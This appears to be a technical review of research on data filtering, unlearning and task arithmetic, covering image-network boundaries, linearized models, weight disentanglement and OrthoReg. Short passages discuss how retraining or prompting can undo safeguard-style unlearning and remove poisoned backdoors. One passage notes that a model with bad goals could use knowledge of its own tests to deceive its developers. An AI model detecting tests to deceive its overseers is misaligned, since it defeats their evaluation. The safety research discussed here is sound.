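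It can also be easier to show that a model is safe if it lacks dangerous knowledge. A company that relies on filters has to argue that nobody will get around them, while a company whose model lacks the knowledge can argue that there is little to protect. Resistance to retraining would be evidence for this. In the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, models trained on filtered data still had less of the knowledge than the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of retraining on relevant papers. Circuit breaking alone failed much sooner, and even retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text undid it. The researchers admit that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands.

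Filtering had smaller drawbacks than the tiger example might suggest. It took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and general test scores barely changed even though the stricter filter discarded nearly a tenth of the documents. The results led O'Brien and colleagues to think that developers more often filter too little than too much. However, the general tests are broad and could miss damage to a neighbouring speciality. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it cannot change an existing model, and banning a new subject would mean training again from the start.

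Barez and colleagues mention two uses of unlearning that ununlearning threatens much less. One is undoing the effect of poisoned data, which someone has planted in a training set to create a hidden weakness. A user has no reason to put that data back. The other is removing what a model knows about its own training and testing, which might otherwise help a model with bad goals deceive its developers. Ununlearning threatens this use more than the first, because the prompts in a test could themselves reveal that it is a test.

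Removing data seems to suit some content rules much better than others. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful material, and found that these did not consistently resist misuse better than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering works better when the misuse requires specific knowledge. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, and a model that has never seen them will probably not guess it, but producing an insult or complying with a harmful request takes no special knowledge. If they are right, removing data could help enforce a ban on particular technical information but would do little to help a regulator stop abusive language.

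## His research on what networks learn and how to edit it

The data-filtering experiments changed a model's knowledge by changing its training data. Ortiz-Jiménez had studied the same link between data and behaviour during his doctorate, using image classifiers, which take little enough compute to retrain many times. In most of these papers, he and his coauthors added a known pattern to the training images or removed one, then measured how the network responded. His later work on task arithmetic edits the weights directly.

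### How image networks use their training data

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each answer, and the border between two regions is a decision boundary. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) located these boundaries by finding the smallest change of a given kind that makes a network change its answer. The larger this change has to be, the farther away the boundary is, and if it has to be enormous, the network practically ignores that kind of change. They found that networks create boundaries only along features that help tell the training classes apart.

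One of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained on it responded to both fine detail and broad shapes. The researchers then removed the fine detail from the training photographs and trained the same network on them for a few more rounds, after which it no longer responded to fine detail. They conclude that a boundary lasts only as long as training includes the features that hold it in place. They connect this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one, though the weights may have kept some trace of the lost feature.

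A network can also fail to learn a useful feature that is present in every training image. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, gave networks a task that should have been trivial. Each image was

$$x=\epsilon\, y\, v+w$$

where $v$ is a fixed wave pattern, $y$ is the class ($+1$ or $-1$), $\epsilon$ is the strength of the pattern, and $w$ is noise that never overlaps with it. A network only has to notice whether the pattern or its negative is present. With 10,000 training images, even the large DenseNet-121 learned this for only a few wave patterns. For the rest it memorized the training images and did badly on new ones, while logistic regression, a much simpler method, did better. The researchers traced much of the problem to pooling layers, which shrink an image by merging neighbouring pixels. Without these layers, the networks did about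 equally well on all the patterns. So a complete list of the training data would not tell a developer what a network had learned from it.

The third paper concerns an approximation that his work on task arithmetic later relied on. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be a network's output for an image $x$ when its weights are $\theta$, and let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights. Near the start,

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+(\theta-\theta_0)^{\top}\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$$

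The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ measures how much the output changes when each weight changes slightly. A linearized model uses the right-hand side in place of the network, so its outputs change in proportion to changes in its weights. It is much easier to analyse, but in earlier studies it did much worse than the real network on standard image tests.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, found that this depends on the task. They gave the CIFAR-10 photographs a series of artificial two-class labels, designed to get steadily harder for a linearized model. The later labels were also harder for real networks, so the approximation predicted the order of difficulty. But the linearized models did much better than the real networks on these labels. During ordinary training, the gradient quickly adapts to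 the training labels. This speeds up training and can help with natural categories, but here it led the networks to overfit.

*Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) examines a failure of adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it. A version that requires less computation makes each alteration in a single step, but networks trained this way sometimes lose all their resistance to stronger attacks within a few updates. The team caused this failure deliberately by adding a faint pattern to each photograph that identified its class. When the pattern was about as strong as the permitted alterations, accuracy under attack fell to zero, although training on the original photographs at the same settings caused no such collapse. The network had also stopped using the photographs'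 real content and relied on the pattern alone.

### Adding and subtracting skills

Developers usually train a model on a large general collection first (pre-training) and then train it a little further on a particular task (fine-tuning). Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, studied the difference that the second step makes to the weights. If $\theta_0$ is the pre-trained weights and $\theta_t^*$ the weights after fine-tuning on task $t$, the task vector is

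$$\tau_t=\theta_t^*-\theta_0$$

Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues had already found that adding a task vector to a model can give it a skill and that subtracting one can take the skill away, a method called task arithmetic.

Suppose a tiny model has two weights, $\theta_0=(3,5)$. Fine-tuning $\theta_0$ on traffic signs changes them to $(4,5)$, and fine-tuning $\theta_0$ on handwritten digits instead changes them to $(3,7)$. The changes, called task vectors, are $(1,0)$ for signs and $(0,2)$ for digits. Adding both to $\theta_0$ gives $(4,7)$, a model that should read signs and digits although nobody trained it on both. Subtracting the digits vector from $\theta_0$ gives $(3,3)$, which should be worse at digits and unchanged on signs. In practice, researchers multiply the vectors by a factor $\alpha$ before adding or subtracting them. They choose $\alpha$ by testing, and it is usually below 1.

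The example is easy because each task changes its own weight. In a real network, both tasks change weights throughout, so one might expect the digits vector to damage sign reading. The 2023 paper's name for the property that prevents this is weight disentanglement, which means that each task vector changes the model's behaviour only on its own task's inputs. Let $\mathcal{D}_t$ be the inputs of task $t$, with no overlap between tasks. A model is disentangled for a set of tasks if

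$$f\Big(x;\theta_0+\sum_t\alpha_t\tau_t\Big)=\sum_t g_t(x;\alpha_t\tau_t)+g_0(x)$$

where $g_t(x;\alpha_t\tau_t)=0$ for every $x$ outside $\mathcal{D}_t$, and $g_0(x)=0$ for every $x$ that belongs to any of the tasks. For a picture of a digit, only the digits term is nonzero, so adding or subtracting the signs vector makes no difference. For a picture of a cat, only $g_0$ remains, and the edited model answers as the original did.

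Real models satisfy this only approximately. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured the error for pairs of tasks by counting how often a model with one task vector and a model with both gave different answers on the first model's task. The error was small close to the pre-trained weights and grew once the factors exceeded 1. This explains why task arithmetic works best with small changes.

### Why fine-tuning is not already linear

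Other researchers had suggested a simpler explanation. If fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, the network may behave like its linearized version throughout, so the effects of two task vectors on the output would add up.

The 2023 paper tested this on CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by finding the text label that fits it best. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of CLIP on eight tasks, including car models, textures, satellite images, traffic signs and handwritten digits. They put the resulting task vectors into the linearized models, which performed clearly worse than the real ones on single tasks. If fine-tuning had been linear, the two would have performed about equally well.

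The nonlinear part might still matter only for learning a task, not for combining tasks. To test this, the researchers added all eight vectors, once in the real network and once in its linearized version. For ViT-B/32, the smallest model, average accuracy was 71.4% in the real network and 57.1% in the linearized one. The larger models had similar gaps, which rules out the linear explanation for CLIP.

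The linearized version still did better at combining and removing skills. After the addition it kept 81.9% of its own single-task accuracy on average, against 76.5% for the real network, and it forgot more when the researchers subtracted a vector. Its skills interfered with each other less, but each was weaker to begin with because the task vectors came from training a different model.

### Training the linearized model itself

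Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore propose fine-tuning the linearized model from the start, so that the task vectors suit the model they are applied to. This closed most of the gap on single tasks and kept the interference low.

The table gives average accuracy in percent over the eight tasks. For subtraction, the researchers removed one task at a time and measured accuracy on that task, so lower is better.

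| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| All eight added, ordinary | 71.4 | 75.5 | 85.1 |
| All eight added, linearized | 76.5 | 81.3 | 88.5 |
| One subtracted, ordinary | 24.0 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| One subtracted, linearized | 10.9 | 11.3 | 7.9 |

To check for side effects, the team also tested the models on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. ViT-B/32 scored 63.4% before subtraction, 60.7% after ordinary subtraction and 60.8% after linearized subtraction. The scores are close because the researchers chose the strongest subtraction that kept at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy. Linearized fine-tuning allowed much more forgetting for the same side effects, at least as measured on ImageNet.

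Linearized fine-tuning improved addition by 5.1 points for ViT-B/32, 5.8 for ViT-B/16 and 3.4 for ViT-L/14, the largest model. The gain was probably smallest for ViT-L/14 because each weight in a larger model has to move less during fine-tuning, so ordinary fine-tuning is already closer to linear. The pattern is less clear for subtraction, where linearized fine-tuning lowered accuracy by a further 13.1, 7.9 and 10.1 points for the same three models.

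Linearized models also take two to three times as long to compute each answer, because they need derivatives as well as ordinary outputs, and training them takes roughly twice the computation and memory. The method doesn't always help, either. With an image model that had learned from ImageNet's fixed categories instead of free text, addition reached 54.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 41.8% after linearized fine-tuning. The linearized skills again interfered less with each other, but each was too weak on its own for this to make up the difference.

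### Where disentanglement comes from

Pre-training seems essential. When the researchers fine-tuned ViT-B/32 from random weights, it did learn something, averaging 48.5% on single tasks. But adding the eight task vectors gave 5.5%, barely above the 5.3% of an untrained network. The linearized version also failed, at 3.8%, so linearity isn't sufficient. It makes the effects of two vectors add up, but the digits vector can still affect pictures of signs.

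The paper does not explain how pre-training produces the property. Co-author Favero (2025) still lists this as an open question two years later in a doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks*. Favero asks which aspects of the training objective and of large, varied data are responsible, and whether developers could pre-train models specifically to be easy to edit.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, propose an answer. They object that weight disentanglement describes what successful task arithmetic looks like without saying what causes it, which seems fair, since the 2023 paper itself shows that the two conditions are equivalent. The cause they suggest is that a good pre-trained model uses separate internal features for separate tasks. In a linearized model, task $j$ leaves task $t$ alone if

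$$\tau_j^{\top}\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)=0\quad\text{for all }x\in\mathcal{D}_t$$

Liu and colleagues prove that if tasks $j$ and $t$ share no features, moving the weights along task $j$'s vector does not change the output on task $t$'s inputs.

The proof assumes that the model behaves linearly, which the 2023 experiments showed to be false for ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, so it describes linearized models better than ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues also accept that real tasks usually share features, as the tiger and the zebra in *UnUnlearning* share stripes. As evidence, they report that the columns of CLIP's weight matrices are nearly perpendicular, as their theory predicts. This support is weak, because long random vectors are also nearly perpendicular, and networks with random weights can't do task arithmetic.

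Their practical method, OrthoReg, has more direct support. It adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_l\big\|(\Delta W^{(l)})^{\top}\Delta W^{(l)}-I\big\|_F^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual training error, $\Delta W^{(l)}$ is the change in the weights of layer $l$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is smallest when the columns of each change are perpendicular and have length 1. In the experiments, the penalty also made the vectors of different tasks closer to perpendicular.

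Liu and colleagues reran the 2023 comparison and obtained similar results. For ViT-B/32, subtraction left 25.05% accuracy on the target task with ordinary fine-tuning and 11.47% with linearized fine-tuning. In their addition tests, the advantage of linearized fine-tuning shrank as model size increased, from 4.4 to 3.6 to 2.1 points. On the largest model, ordinary fine-tuning with OrthoReg reached 88.23%, compared with 86.19% for linearized fine-tuning, and avoided the overhead of a linearized model.

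For forgetting, linearized fine-tuning is still clearly better. On the largest model, it left 8.36% accuracy on the target task, compared with 16.33% for ordinary fine-tuning with OrthoReg. Adding OrthoReg to linearized fine-tuning made no difference there. Developers can now combine skills with less compute than the 2023 method requires, but they may still have reason to use that method to remove a skill.

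### Whether subtraction is unlearning

Subtracting a task vector is a form of approximate unlearning that targets a skill instead of particular data. CLIP could already read some digits after pre-training. To make it forget, the researchers trained it to read them better, then moved the weights in the opposite direction. To remove a dangerous skill this way, a developer would first have to train a model to be better at it.

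As with WMDP scores, low accuracy here could mean that the skill was removed or only suppressed. Anyone who has the task vector can also restore the original weights exactly by adding it back. The 2023 paper did not test how quickly someone without the vector could retrain the skill.

The requirement for separate inputs is also easier to meet with pictures than with text. Photographs of digits are easy to tell apart from photographs of cars, but a harmless and a harmful request to a language model can be worded identically.

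The 2023 experiments measured forgetting in image classifiers, with a fixed set of text labels for each task. They did not test whether a prompt could restore the forgotten skill. The paper also examined one language model, T5, after fine-tuning it to judge film reviews and to answer questions. It found low interference between the two task vectors near the pre-trained weights, but did not measure forgetting in T5.

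The definition of disentanglement gives some reason to expect that a prompt might recover a removed skill. A perfectly disentangled edit changes the model only on the task's own inputs. If a user puts an explanation before a question, the combined text may be unlike anything in the set the developer used to compute the task vector. The edited model would then answer as the original did.
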